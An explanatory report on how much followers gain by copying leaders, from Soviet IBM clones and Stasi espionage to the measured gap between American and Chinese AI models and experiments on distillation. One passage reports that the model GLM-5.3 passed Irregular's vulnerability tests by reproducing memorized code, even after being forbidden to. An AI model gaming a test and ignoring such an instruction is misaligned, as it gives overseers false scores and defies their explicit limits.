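In AI, chips are the nearest equivalent of uranium and reactors. General Leslie Groves, who ran the American atomic bomb project, tried to keep the world's uranium in Western hands and claimed in December 1945 to control about 90% of the supply of uranium and thorium. The attempt failed because Soviet prospectors found ore once they looked hard enough. That failure is weak evidence about export controls on chips, since advanced chips can't be mined.

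### Soviet copies of IBM computers

*Minding the Gap* (Cappiello, 2010) describes Soviet computing in the late 1950s as a real challenge to the West. During the 1960s the Soviet government chose to copy the IBM System/360, a family of computers that could all run the same programs. Cappiello dates the decision to 1967, but Holland (1974), in *Soviet Cybernetics Review, Vol. 4, No. 3*, reports that a senior official had leaked it about ten years before he wrote. Copying the System/360 would let the Soviet Union avoid the risk of a new design and gain access to IBM's large library of software.

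CIA's *Soviet RYAD Computer Program* (1973) found that the programme to build the copies, known as the Ryad series, was at least three years behind schedule. Soviet planners had apparently counted on making 3,000 to 5,000 machines a year by 1975, but the agency expected a few hundred. When the programme began, Soviet factories were not yet mass-producing integrated circuits, the chips the design depended on. Stolen IBM machines had probably made it easier to build a prototype, but they did not help the Soviets mass-produce it.

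The CIA's *Use of Western Technology in the Ryad Computers* (1980) estimated that the Soviet bloc lagged the West by about seven years in the mid-1970s and expected the gap to grow. By the late 1980s, it predicted, the bloc would be using machines comparable to Western models of the early 1970s. IBM's technical documents, both public and proprietary, had helped the copiers more than its hardware had. The quality of the copies varied. An East German model ran IBM's operating system unmodified, while Hungarian engineers failed to run an IBM program on a different model.

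Cappiello blames the decision to copy for ending original Soviet work and making the country dependent on Western innovation. Mikhail Sulim, a former deputy minister of the radio industry, also came to think it was the wrong choice. The growing lag doesn't prove them right, because poor components, old production methods and bad coordination would have held back a Soviet design too. But copying clearly constrained the Soviet bloc's later machines, which had to stay compatible with IBM's architecture.

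An AI developer that copies a rival is less constrained. It can train a model on the rival's answers without adopting the rival's internal design, and it can change its own design for the next model. The difficulties with production apply more closely to AI. Because IBM's operating system was software, a copy worked as well as the original, but only on a machine good enough to run it.

### What East Germany gained from its spies

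The Soviet cases rest on judgements about what would have happened without copying. *Industrial Espionage and Productivity* (Glitz and Meyersson, 2020) estimates this statistically for East Germany. Its data come from the foreign intelligence branch of the Stasi, the East German security service, whose database survived the fall of the Berlin Wall by luck. According to their working paper (Glitz and Meyersson, 2017), the database contains 189,725 pieces of scientific and technical information from 2,968 informants, nearly all of it from 1968 to 1989. Each entry has a date, a source and keywords. Glitz and Meyersson matched the most common keywords to 16 industrial sectors. Computers and electronics had by far the most entries, over 100,000.

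For each sector they estimated total factor productivity, the part of output that the amounts of labour and capital do not explain. If *W* is West German productivity in a sector and *E* is East German productivity, the gap is ln(*W*/*E*). Their main equation, simplified, is

change in ln(*W*/*E*) over the next three years = *ρ* × (information received in the past three years ÷ output) + other terms.

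The other terms control for the existing gap, differences in patent applications (a stand-in for research), and lasting differences between sectors and between periods. A negative *ρ* means that espionage narrowed the gap. In the working paper, *ρ* is −0.049, so a sector that received one standard deviation more information narrowed its gap by 6.9 percentage points. In the published article, the figure is 7.3 points.

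This correlation could be misleading, because spies may have found more to steal where West German industry was inventing more, or the Stasi may have concentrated on sectors it expected to catch up or fall behind. Glitz and Meyersson therefore repeated the estimate in two ways that depend less on the Stasi's choices. One used only the flow of information expected from informants already active in 1970, and the other used the loss of productive informants who stopped reporting. Both gave larger effects than the original method. They also found that the stolen information did not predict the productivity of 18 other developed countries relative to West Germany, as expected, since East Germany did not share it with those countries.

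The published article estimates that without espionage, East German productivity relative to West German would have been 13.3% lower at the end of the Cold War. The working paper's estimate is equivalent to about 6%, so the direction of the effect is more certain than its size. Even with espionage, West German industry was nearly three times as productive in 1989, by the working paper's figures. In electronics, the Stasi's main target, the West German advantage still grew from 376% in 1972 to 416% in 1989, but it would have reached 562% without espionage.

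Stasi evaluators rated only 2.8% of the intelligence items they graded as "very valuable", and these had by far the largest effect on productivity. Items of average value, about two-thirds of the total, had no measurable effect. Espionage also helped most in sectors where East Germany was already close to the West. In the quarter of cases with the smallest gap, *ρ* was −0.388, and in the quarter with the largest gap it was indistinguishable from zero. Glitz and Meyersson suggest that engineers closer to the frontier could make better use of stolen information. If the same is true in AI, Chinese developers would gain more from a stolen method than Russian developers would.

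East Germany's own research suffered, with sectors that received more stolen information later applying for fewer patents. An increase of one standard deviation in the information received was associated with a fall of about 0.16 applications per million euros of output, roughly half the average rate. In the working paper's simulation, this decline cancelled about a quarter of the productivity gain from espionage. Patents are an imperfect measure here, because a factory working from stolen designs has less to patent and good reason to avoid attention.

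Meyersson told the journal *Science* that espionage was a way to keep up, not a strategy for leading the world (quoted in OODA Loop). The historian Kristie Macrakis is harsher, concluding that Stasi spying was mostly futile as a way of surpassing the West and that East Germany should have invested in innovation (Gudrais 2008). Her verdict is compatible with the statistics if the aim was to lead, but espionage was a bargain as a way to lose less ground. Glitz and Meyersson put the benefit at about 7.3 billion Deutsche Mark in 1988, while the foreign intelligence service reportedly had an annual operating budget of 13.5 million Deutsche Mark and 17.5 million East German marks.

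East Germany mostly came to rely on copying instead of putting the savings into its own research, but its state-run factories faced little competition. Chinese AI companies compete with one another, and a company that only copies has little advantage over a domestic rival that does the same.

### Why a stolen design may not be enough

China's difficulties with fighter aircraft suggest another limit on copying. Gilli and Gilli argue in *Why China Has Not Caught Up Yet* (2019) that imitation has become much harder as weapons have become more complex. Before the First World War, Germany could build battleships comparable to HMS *Dreadnought*, the British ship that had made older battleships obsolete. A century later, China was struggling to match American fighters despite reverse engineering and cyber espionage.

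Modern weapons are hard to copy partly because they require great precision. In *China's Rise and Modern Military Technology* (The Diplomat, 2019), the Gillis point out that even a 0.1% chance of engine failure is unacceptable in a fighter with only one engine. China lagged in engines and aerospace software as well as in stealth. Copying also requires tacit knowledge, the know-how that skilled people have but cannot fully write down. In War on the Rocks, the Gillis argue that much of the know-how behind new weapons is tacit, which makes it very hard to steal.

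Robert Farley, an expert on military technology, replied in The Diplomat's *From the Dreadnought to Modern Stealth* (2019) that governments also block imitation by law, through export controls, intellectual property rules and anti-proliferation treaties. The treaties exist because technical difficulty doesn't stop weapons from spreading. He added that the Gillis say little about the arms trade, which lets a country buy what it cannot make. This is a serious objection, because either technical difficulty or legal restrictions could explain China's lag. If the restrictions caused much of it, imitation may be easier than the Gillis think.

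China's progress also suggests that stolen technology becomes more useful as a country's factories improve. Testimony in the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission's *Factors influencing the advancement of China's military technology* attributed better Chinese weapons mainly to improved manufacturing combined with foreign technology, some of it acquired through espionage. Since the Gillis wrote, China has begun to fit its J-20 stealth fighter with Chinese engines instead of Russian ones, so the delay caused by the technology's complexity was not permanent.

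For AI, the argument applies least to the finished model, because a copied weights file is identical to the original, while a copied engine may differ in small but dangerous ways. The argument applies better to making advanced chips and training the next model, which both depend on experience that engineers may never have written down.

### Independent invention and the hydrogen bomb

A follower can also discover for itself what the leader is hiding. In *Are Inventions Inevitable?* (1922), the sociologists William Ogburn and Dorothy Thomas listed 148 inventions and discoveries that two or more people had made independently, such as calculus and natural selection. They argued that such steps become more or less inevitable once the necessary knowledge exists. The sociologist Robert Merton claimed in *Singletons and Multiples in Scientific Discovery* (1961) that independent multiple discovery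 is the normal pattern. He thought many discoveries appear to have a single author only because other researchers stopped working on the problem when they heard someone had solved it. He and Elinor Barber had examined 264 multiple discoveries, of which 179 had two discoverers, 51 had three and 17 had four.

These lists are good evidence that discoveries are hard to protect through secrecy alone, but weaker evidence that discoveries are inevitable. Merton's numbers are close to what chance would produce. If each possible discovery had one finder on average, with finders distributed at random, the Poisson distribution predicts three times as many pairs as triples and four times as many triples as quadruples. Merton's ratios are 3.5 and 3. The same assumption implies that about 37% of possible discoveries would have no finder in the period. The lists also don't show that rivals make discoveries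 at the same time, since independent discoveries may be years apart.

Rivals who have an idea at almost the same time may still build it years apart. Zeldovich and Khariton's estimate for a uranium bomb came within about a year of a similar one by Otto Frisch and Rudolf Peierls in Britain, and both drew on a published paper by Peierls. The first American and Soviet bombs were still four years apart.

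The hydrogen bomb is a better test of independent invention, because the Soviet Union gave stolen information to only one of two design groups. In 1948 Fuchs passed on an early American concept, the "classical Super". Zeldovich's group received it, but Igor Tamm's group, which included Andrei Sakharov, did not. The classical Super turned out to be unworkable. Sakharov devised a different design, a "layer cake" of fissile material and fusion fuel, and the Soviet Union tested it in August 1953.

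The United States had already tested a ten-megaton device in November 1952. Sakharov's layer cake yielded about 400 kilotons, and designers could not scale it up indefinitely. Soviet physicists later found a two-stage design equivalent to the American one and tested it in November 1955. Holloway believes they found it themselves. Just before the test, the project's leaders wrote to Nikita Khrushchev that they didn't know whether the Americans had the same idea, but thought it likely from the size of the American explosions. Those explosions had also shown them that a much more powerful bomb was possible, which may have encouraged them to keep looking.

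The Soviet Union was nine months behind the United States if the layer cake counts as a hydrogen bomb, and three years behind if only the two-stage design does. Even three years is less than the 49-month lag with the atomic bomb, for which the Soviet Union had a stolen design. By the 1950s it had reactors, weapons laboratories and experienced staff, which probably mattered more than any document.

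Despite having similar weapon designs, the Soviet Union had a much smaller nuclear stockpile, which Holloway puts at roughly a tenth of the American one for most of the 1950s. A country with a frontier AI model but a tenth of its rival's chips would similarly be able to do the same kinds of work as its rival, but much less of it at once.

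## Measurements of the gap between American and Chinese models

Since 2023, every model to lead the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) has been American. Using models released up to December 2025, Epoch AI calculated that the best Chinese models trailed by an average of seven months, ranging from four to 14. Other estimates published in 2026 range from a few weeks to about a year. Most of the difference comes from which tests researchers use, and much of the rest from which models they count.

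### How test scores become a gap in months

To express a gap in months, a researcher needs each model's score and release date. A single benchmark doesn't provide useful scores for long. Epoch AI notes that benchmarks tend to saturate within one to three years, meaning that the best models get nearly everything right and their scores become too similar to rank them. Harder benchmarks replace the old ones, but many older models are never run on them.

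The ECI joins such tests together using item response theory, a statistical method from educational testing. The blogger scaling01 (2026), in *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, explains how it works. Each model has a capability *C*. Each benchmark has a difficulty *D* and a slope *a*, which measures how sharply scores rise with capability. The model's expected score on the benchmark is

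1 / (1 + exp(−*a*(*C* − *D*))),

where exp is the exponential function. A model whose capability equals the benchmark's difficulty should score 50%. If the difficulty is 150 and the slope is 0.2, a model at 145 should score 27%, a model at 155 should score 73%, and a model at 170 should score 98%. Software searches for the capabilities, difficulties and slopes that together best predict all the known scores. Two models that never took the same test can then share a scale, provided that other models link their tests.

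Epoch AI scores a model on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) only if it has results from at least four benchmarks. The scale is arbitrary, with Claude 3.5 Sonnet fixed at 130 and GPT-5 at 150, so percentage differences between scores are meaningless. It is more useful to convert gaps in points into time. Epoch AI found that the frontier has risen by 14 points a year since September 2024, so one point corresponds to about 26 days of progress.

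### Kimi K3 as an example

Moonshot announced Kimi K3 on 16 July 2026. Epoch had run only some of its tests on the model by then, so scaling01 combined Epoch's results with Moonshot's and calculated an ECI of 155.5 (90% confidence interval 153.9 to 158.2). That put Kimi K3 between OpenAI's GPT-5.3 Codex, released on 5 February, and GPT-5.4 Pro, released on 5 March. Kimi K3 came out 161 days after the first and 133 days after the second, so the backward-looking gap was between 4.4 and 5.3 months.

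Progress comes in jumps as models are released, so the measured gap depends on which release happens to lie nearby. Fitting a line through each country's best models and measuring the distance between the lines instead gave a gap of 6.1 months. This reduces the effect of release timing, but it would also hide a real change of pace if Kimi K3 marked one.

The forward-looking gap requires a forecast. Anthropic had launched a stronger model, Mythos Preview, on 7 April and had scored it only on its own version of the index. That score converts to about 161 on Epoch's scale, roughly 5.5 points above Kimi K3. Moonshot's models had been gaining 13.8 points a year, and their trend line reaches 161 on 23 December 2026, 8.6 months after Mythos Preview's launch. Z.ai's trend line reaches it on 31 December, after 8.8 months. A trend line through the best models of all Chinese developers reaches it in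 March 2027, after 11 months.

These figures count from April, when the leading model reached that level. On Moonshot's trend, the wait from Kimi K3's release is a little over five months. The backward-looking gap does not depend on Mythos Preview's score, because American models had already passed Kimi K3's level by March.

The blogger also repeated the backward-looking calculation with the Intelligence Index of Artificial Analysis, a benchmarking firm. Kimi K3 ranked above Anthropic's Opus 4.8, which was 49 days old, and below its Fable 5, which was 37 days old. This put the gap at 1.2 to 1.6 months, compared with five months in the earlier calculation for the same model on the same day. Agent and short coding tasks make up 58% of the index, which scaling01 considers a measure of everyday usefulness more than of general ability.

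### What governments and other researchers found

The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the American government's testing centre, found in 2025 that DeepSeek's models were behind American ones. In November of that year it found the same of Moonshot's Kimi K2 Thinking, then the best Chinese model. CAISI (2026) estimated that DeepSeek V4 Pro was about eight months behind. It tested the model on nine benchmarks in five fields, including cybersecurity, software and mathematics, and ran it on chips that CAISI rented. OpenAI's GPT-5.5, which came out at about the same time, scored 460 points higher on CAISI's combined scale, which means its odds of solving a given task were roughly 14 times as high.

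CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) found that GLM-5.2, released in June 2026, performed about as well overall as GPT-5.2, released in December 2025. In cybersecurity, it performed as well as Opus 4.6, which was only four months older.

*How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI), compared models on cybersecurity alone. It found that recent open-weight models performed like closed models released four to seven months earlier, whereas the gap was six to ten months through most of 2025. On 70 short tasks, GLM-5.2 matched models released four months before it. In simulated networks, where a model has to carry out a long attack unaided, it got only as far as a model almost seven months older. AISI warned against drawing conclusions about other abilities, and did not assume that later open-weight models would match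 the large jump that Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 had made in April.

*UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) found that Kimi K3 did better than GLM-5.2 but fell well short of the best American models. In a simulated 32-step attack, Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average, GLM-5.2 reached step 11 and the best American models reached step 28.5. Of 41 known flaws in the Chrome browser, the best American models turned an average of 20 into attacks that could run arbitrary code, while Kimi K3 turned none. Later that year, Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* used a cybersecurity version of the ECI to estimate that Z.ai's newer GLM-5.3 was six to seven months behind the leading models.

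Epoch AI's *Open models lag closed models by 4 months* gives a lower figure for open-weight models in general, an average lag of four months. It took the best open-weight model on each day from 1 January to 28 May 2026 and looked for the last date on which the frontier model was not significantly better. But Epoch AI also put the average difference at 8 ECI points, which is nearly seven months of progress at the frontier's usual pace. The four-month figure is probably lower because the method counts a statistical tie as having caught up, and ECI scores are uncertain enough to make ties common.

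Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser and campaigns for open models, estimated the gap at 4.4 months in September 2026, according to Tom's Hardware's *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind*. The estimate uses data from the evaluator METR on the length of tasks that models can complete, measured by how long the tasks take people. Mozilla also calculated that this length doubles every 3.9 months for open models and every 5.5 months for closed ones. If both rates held, open models would catch up in about 11 months. This forecast is fragile because scaling01 puts the doubling time for AI models on software tasks at about four months, and if closed models improved at that rate, they would stay ahead for years.

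### Why Stanford and Epoch disagree about who has led

Stanford University's AI Index, an annual survey of the field, reported an American lead of 2.7% in March 2026 and found that the lead had switched between the two countries. Epoch found that every frontier model was American. Both findings can be right because Stanford used votes from Arena, a website where people compare answers from two unnamed models, while Epoch used tests with known answers.

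Arena turns the votes into ratings like those of chess players. On the usual scale, a model rated *d* points above another should win 1/(1 + 10^(−*d*/400)) of their contests. At ratings near 1,500, a lead of 2.7% is about 40 points, so voters would prefer the higher-rated model 56% of the time. When the lead is this small, an ordinary new release can change which model leads.

Arena ranks models by users' votes on answers to their own questions, and few users can check an answer to a research problem in mathematics. According to The Decoder's *Moonshot's Kimi K3 outperforms Fable 5 in frontend code*, Kimi K3 took first place in Arena's ranking for building web pages, with 1,679 points against 1,631 for Fable 5. But it solved about 39% of the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a set of expert mathematics problems, while some American models solved close to 90%. Arena's rankings are good evidence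 of what customers will like, which matters for sales, but the hard tests are more informative about who is closest to general capabilities.

### Public tests, private tests and the developer's own choice

DeepSeek's own report made V4 Pro look about as good as American models two months older. CAISI put the gap at eight months. It had committed to its tests before seeing any results, and two of them used non-public questions. One of these two, PortBench, requires a model to rewrite a program in a different programming language. V4 Pro scored 44% on it and GPT-5.5 scored 78%.

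GLM-5.2 showed the same pattern, scoring 42% on PortBench against 80% for Mythos Preview. Both models scored at least 95% on three public sets of competition mathematics problems, so those tests could not have revealed a large gap.

Håvard Tveit Ihle of the Norwegian Defence Research Establishment found something similar across many models, as reported in Hindustan Times' *China is having another AI moment*. Chinese models were four to six months behind on public tests and eight to ten months behind on private ones. He thinks Chinese developers "teach to the test", possibly without meaning to. CAISI belongs to a government with an interest in the result, so Ihle's agreement makes bias a less likely explanation for CAISI's findings.

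There is at least one clear exception. On 19 June 2026 Artificial Analysis published a new test of office work, such as sorting through messy files. GLM-5.2 could not have trained for the test, but it beat GPT-5.5, which was then two months old. So the private-test penalty is only a tendency, and it probably varies with the kind of work.

Some models also score higher because they memorized the answers in training. The security company Irregular planted flaws in open-source programs and asked GLM-5.3 to find them. In about 80% of the successful runs that Irregular examined, the model had used code it memorized in training, according to Help Net Security's *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers* (2026). In separate tests, it did so even after Irregular had forbidden it to reproduce remembered code. Irregular had also seen closed models do this, so scores are less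 reliable on both sides, but these findings don't show which side gains more. Epoch cites some evidence that open-weight developers tune their models to benchmarks more aggressively, which would mean the ECI understates their lag.

The table gives estimates of the backward-looking gap for three Chinese models. The Artificial Analysis index estimates for the first two models come from *How far behind is open-source AI?*, yaroslavvb's personal website that tracks open-weight models.

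| Model | Tests | Months behind |
| --- | --- | --- |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro (April 2026) | DeepSeek's own selection | about 2 |
| | Artificial Analysis index | 2.2 |
| | UK AISI, short cyber tasks | 5 |
| | CAISI, five fields | about 8 |
| GLM-5.2 (June 2026) | Artificial Analysis index | 3.4 |
| | UK AISI, cyber | 4 to 7 |
| | CAISI, overall | about 6 |
| | WeirdML, unusual machine-learning tasks | about 7 |
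| | SimpleBench, trick questions | about 12 |
| Kimi K3 (July 2026) | Artificial Analysis index | 1.2 to 1.6 |
| | ECI, calculated by scaling01 | 4.4 to 5.3 |

For each model, the Artificial Analysis index puts the gap at less than four months, while the broader or less public tests mostly put it at four to eight. Four to eight months is the better estimate of the gap in general ability for mid-2026. It may be slightly too high for cybersecurity, because UK AISI made no special effort to get the best performance out of the open-weight models it tested.

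A score also doesn't reflect how much computation a model used to achieve it. Hindustan Times cites a study in which a DeepSeek model used 23 times as many tokens as an OpenAI model to get essentially the same result. Chinese models can still be cheaper to use because their prices per token are so much lower. V4 Pro cost less than the most comparable American model on five of the seven benchmarks for which CAISI compared costs.

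### From July to November 2026

Kimi K3's release convinced some observers that the gap had closed. Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) contrasted the model's results with the earlier view that China was six to 12 months behind. Ryan Fedasiuk of the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank, wrote a report titled "China has caught up in frontier AI", according to Flanders-China's *Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 model reduces AI gap with U.S.* But Kimi K3 soon fell from third place to ninth on the Artificial Analysis index, where newer models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Meta and SpaceXAI had passed it by mid-September, according to The Korea Times' *As world debates risks of AI, China closes technology gap with US*.

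Bloomberg Intelligence, a research firm, meanwhile reported that the gap had almost closed, based on LiveBench, a public set of questions and puzzles. ChinaTechNews.com's *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%* (2026) cites the firm's figures of 9% for May and 6% for June. The Business Times' *US lead in AI over China narrows after DeepSeek gains* (2026) gives a figure of 3% after DeepSeek released V4.1 Flash in September, down from 15% earlier in the year.

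The last figure comes from scores of 81.1 for DeepSeek's model and 83.4 for Anthropic's. DeepSeek's model lost about 14% more points than Anthropic's. As scores approach 100, the percentage gap between them has to shrink, even if the stronger model's lead is growing on problems that the test leaves out. Only three of LiveBench's top 15 models were Chinese.

In late November, *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat* (Tom's Hardware) reported Artificial Analysis scores of 65 for the best public American model, Claude Fable 5.2, and 47 for the best Chinese one, Kimi K3.1 Pro. By the percentage method, that is a gap of 28%, less than two months after Bloomberg Intelligence had reported 3%.

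In those weeks, American companies released stronger models, and Artificial Analysis changed its tests, adding some on which Chinese models do less well, such as a measure of how often a model makes things up. The Chinese models themselves did not get worse. Nobody has published how much of the 18-point difference comes from each cause, so it would be wrong to read all of it as a sudden American advance. *Are Open Models Catching Up?* (Cloutier, Kan and colleagues, 2026) argues that any benchmark reflects the period in which it was made, so a single fixed set of benchmarks cannot give a fair history of the gap. But changing the set makes scores from different months hard to compare.

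Epoch's index has a milder form of the same difficulty. Aigazine's *Epoch AI updates Capability Index with stronger benchmarking method* describes a switch to using each model's best result across its settings. The gap between Google's Gemini 3 Pro and DeepSeek-V3.2 fell from 9.4 points in an earlier version of Epoch's scores to 7.0 in a later one, although neither model had changed. That 2.4-point difference equals two months of progress at the frontier's usual pace.

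Tom's Hardware also wrote that Chinese models might fall up to nine months behind if tighter chip rules and better defences against copying slow Chinese developers down. The article supports this forecast with the six-to-seven-month gap for GLM-5.3, which it presents as a gap in intelligence, but Barry measured it only in cybersecurity.

In July, the trend lines on the Artificial Analysis index projected that Moonshot would pass Anthropic in February 2027. The later scores count against this kind of extrapolation. The lines that scaling01 fitted to the two countries' ECI scores never crossed. In *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing*, Qian observed in December that evaluations over the past year had consistently put Chinese models behind, but that talk of China catching up had continued.

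### How close together developers in the same country are

If several companies are likely to reach general capabilities at about the same time, they should already be reaching lower levels of capability within a short time of each other. Epoch's scores from spring 2026 provide a direct check of this. The table shows each developer's best-scoring model.

| Developer | Model | ECI | Confidence interval |
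| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| OpenAI | GPT-5.5 Pro | 159.4 | 155.8 to 167.5 |
| Google | Gemini 3.1 Pro | 156.6 | 154.4 to 164.9 |
| Anthropic | Claude Opus 4.7 | 156.2 | 153.1 to 164.1 |
| Meta | Muse Spark | 155.1 | 151.5 to 163.7 |
| Moonshot | Kimi K2.6 | 151.6 | 148.4 to 159.3 |
| Alibaba | Qwen 3.6 Max (Preview) | 150.2 | 147.0 to 159.1 |
| Z.ai | GLM-5.1 | 149.9 | 147.6 to 157.1 |

The four American companies are within 4.2 points of one another, or about three and a half months at the frontier's usual pace. The three Chinese companies are within 1.7 points, or about six weeks. The intervals overlap so much that the order within each country is uncertain. Meta, the lowest-scoring American company, is 3.5 points ahead of Moonshot, the highest-scoring Chinese company.

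The lead also moves quickly among the American companies. Anthropic and OpenAI each released a model on 5 February 2026, and the two models scored within 0.6 points of each other. Google passed both on 19 February, and OpenAI retook the lead on 5 March. Anthropic probably went ahead in April with Mythos Preview. At least three companies have been reaching each new level within weeks of one another, which is strong evidence that American companies could soon match, or do without, any method a rival had.

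The gap may not stay this small. By scaling01's estimate, Anthropic has been gaining 25 ECI points a year (18 without Mythos Preview), compared with 16 for Z.ai, 14 for OpenAI and just under 14 for Moonshot. At these rates, Z.ai is catching up with OpenAI but falling further behind Anthropic. Each rate is based on only a few models, so one strong release could change the order.

In *Why China's AI bench is harder to beat than any single lab*, Gul (2026) counts three American companies competing for the frontier and dozens of Chinese companies making competitive models, including the food-delivery firm Meituan. He suggests that no single Chinese company may ever overtake the American leaders on every measure, but that different companies may lead in different areas, as ByteDance has in video. More competitors make it more likely that one of them finds something new, but they also divide China's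 chips and engineers among more projects.

### Models that companies have not released

All these measurements compare announced models, usually by release date. Anthropic's staff had access to a version of Mythos Preview from 24 February 2026, six weeks before its launch. Counting from that date would add 1.4 months to the forward-looking gaps to Mythos Preview. *GLM-5.2 is the new best open model* says one can argue that GLM-5.2 is four to seven months behind, but only by ignoring Mythos-class models and counting from public release.

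In July, scaling01 suspected that OpenAI and Anthropic were holding back stronger models because the models could help with cyberattacks and weapons development, and because the law on releasing them was unclear. Governments can also delay or interrupt access. On 12 June 2026 the Trump administration barred non-Americans from using Fable 5, and Anthropic switched it off for everyone in response. An apparent Chinese gain over a few months may therefore reflect American caution about making models available.

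Chinese companies must also have models in testing, so the fair comparison would be between the best internal models on each side. Outsiders can rarely make that comparison, although CAISI did test Mythos Preview. American companies probably hold models back longer, and scaling01 guesses that their more thorough safety testing alone adds about a month to the true gap.

The gap between released models is the relevant one for customers and for a rival that wants to train on a model's answers, because outsiders can't query an unreleased model. If AI is speeding up AI research, the gap between companies' best internal models matters more, because a company can use its best model to help develop the next one long before releasing either.

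## Experiments on training a model with another model's outputs

In distillation, a "student" model learns from the outputs of a "teacher" model. The value of distillation is easier to measure than that of most copying because researchers can carry out the whole process themselves and then give both models the same tests.

### Matching probabilities and copying text

The original method, which Geoffrey Hinton and two colleagues described in 2015, uses the probabilities that the teacher gives to every possible next token. Suppose the teacher gives three candidate words probabilities of 70%, 20% and 10%, while the student gives them 50%, 30% and 20%. Training adjusts the student's weights to reduce the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence,

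KL(*q* ‖ *p*) = Σ *q*(*v*) log(*q*(*v*) / *p*(*v*)),

where *q*(*v*) is the teacher's probability for token *v*, *p*(*v*) is the student's, and the sum covers the whole vocabulary. With natural logarithms, the divergence in the example is 0.085. It is zero only when the two models agree exactly. Developers often mix this with the ordinary pretraining loss, as Lu and Liu (2026), in *Strong Teacher Not Needed?*, did:

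loss = (1 − α) × pretraining loss + α × KL divergence.

At α = 0 the student learns only from the original text, and at α = 1 only from the teacher.

Outside customers can rarely use this method with a closed model, as *StatLLaMA* (2026) points out, because the seller doesn't give them the probabilities. They can only train on text. The customer sends the teacher a large set of questions, saves the answers, discards the bad ones and fine-tunes the student on the rest. The loss, as *Protecting Language Models Against Unauthorized Distillation through Trace Rewriting* (2026) sets it out, is

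−Σ log *P*(next token of the answer | question and answer so far),

where *P* is the student's probability and the sum covers every token of every answer. This is the pretraining loss with the teacher's answers in place of web pages.

In the example, if the teacher writes the first word, the student learns only to make that word more likely, and doesn't learn that the teacher also gave the second word a 20% chance. But over many samples, each word appears in proportion to the teacher's probabilities, so on average the student's weights move in the same direction as under the first method. Training on text is a noisier way to learn the same thing. A customer can partly make up for the noise by collecting more samples, but more samples don't make up for a reasoning trace that the seller hides.

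### The negative result of 2023

An early study found that copying text barely worked. In *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs*, Gudibande, Wallace and colleagues (2023) fine-tuned models of 1.5 to 13 billion weights on ChatGPT's answers, using up to 150 million tokens, mostly from conversations that users had posted online. About 70 crowd workers compared the fine-tuned models' answers to 255 requests with ChatGPT's, and still rated roughly 70% of them as equal or better.

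On standard tests of knowledge and programming, however, the imitators did no better than the models they started from, and sometimes did worse. They had learned ChatGPT's confident, well-organised style but not its accuracy, and the crowd workers had often missed the errors. Using more imitation data didn't help, but starting from a larger model did.

Imitating ChatGPT on one narrow task worked much better than imitating it broadly. When Gudibande and colleagues had ChatGPT write 6,000 factual questions and answers in the style of one test, a student model trained on them quickly approached ChatGPT's accuracy on that test. They concluded that broad imitation would need either far more data or a stronger starting model.

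Developers now have distillation sets that may contain billions of tokens, and open-weight starting models that are much better than those of 2023. Because reasoning models write out their working, a student model can also learn how to check a step or abandon a bad approach, which a short chatbot answer doesn't show.

### DeepSeek's students

The best-known evidence for this change comes from *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), DeepSeek's paper on its R1 reasoning model. DeepSeek fine-tuned several open-weight models on 800,000 examples generated with R1. It did not also train these models with reinforcement learning, although it expected that doing so would improve them substantially. The table gives the percentage of correct answers on AIME 2024 (a hard mathematics competition for American school students), MATH-500 (easier competition problems), GPQA Diamond (graduate-level science) and LiveCodeBench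 (programming).

| Model | AIME | MATH | GPQA | LiveCodeBench |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| R1, the teacher | 79.8 | 97.3 | 71.5 | 65.9 |
| Qwen student, 32 billion weights | 72.6 | 94.3 | 62.1 | 57.2 |
| Qwen student, 14 billion | 69.7 | 93.9 | 59.1 | 53.1 |
| Qwen student, 7 billion | 55.5 | 92.8 | 49.1 | 37.6 |
| Qwen student, 1.5 billion | 28.9 | 83.9 | 33.8 | 16.9 |
| Qwen, 32 billion, reinforcement learning only | 47.0 | 91.6 | 55.0 | 40.2 |
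| GPT-4o, for comparison | 9.3 | 74.6 | 49.9 | 32.9 |

The largest Qwen student came within about seven points of R1 on AIME. The smallest beat OpenAI's GPT-4o in mathematics but was well behind it in science and programming, so a high score on one kind of test does not show that a tiny student matches a frontier model overall.

Other developers could do the same with R1's text. *1.4 Million Open-Source Distilled Reasoning Dataset to Empower Large Language Model Training* (2025) describes a student built from the same 32-billion-weight starting model as DeepSeek's own student. It scored 72.7% on AIME, almost exactly the same as DeepSeek's. But R1 shows its full reasoning, which gives developers more to work with than a closed model that shows customers only a summary.

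The amount of data needed depends on the task. *Making Small Language Models Efficient Reasoners* (2025) compared DeepSeek's students with models fine-tuned on about a thousand carefully chosen examples. At 32 billion weights, the model fine-tuned on the small set matched DeepSeek's student on GPQA (60% each) and came close on MATH (87% against 91%), but reached only 37% on AIME, against 83%. At 1.5 billion weights, the model fine-tuned on the small set fell far short even on MATH.

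Very small student models may be unable to learn from a teacher model at all. *Solving Without Stopping* (2026) tested on-policy distillation, in which the student writes the answers and the teacher supplies probabilities for each token. It scored each student on the majority vote over its attempts at each problem. Distillation raised accuracy from 66% to 79% for a student with 4 billion weights, but accuracy stayed at 40% for one with 0.6 billion.

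### Learning to reason without a teacher's traces

DeepSeek also trained a model called R1-Zero by reinforcement learning alone, with no examples of reasoning to imitate. It started from DeepSeek-V3-Base, a pretrained model with 671 billion weights. For each question the model wrote 16 answers, and a program rewarded those that were correct and in the right format. The training method scores each answer against the others in its group:

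advantage = (reward − average reward) / standard deviation of the rewards.

If 4 of the 16 answers are right and earn 1 point each, each right answer gets an advantage of 1.73 and each wrong one gets −0.58. Training then makes the tokens in the right answers more likely. If all 16 are wrong, the rewards are identical, so the model learns nothing from the question.

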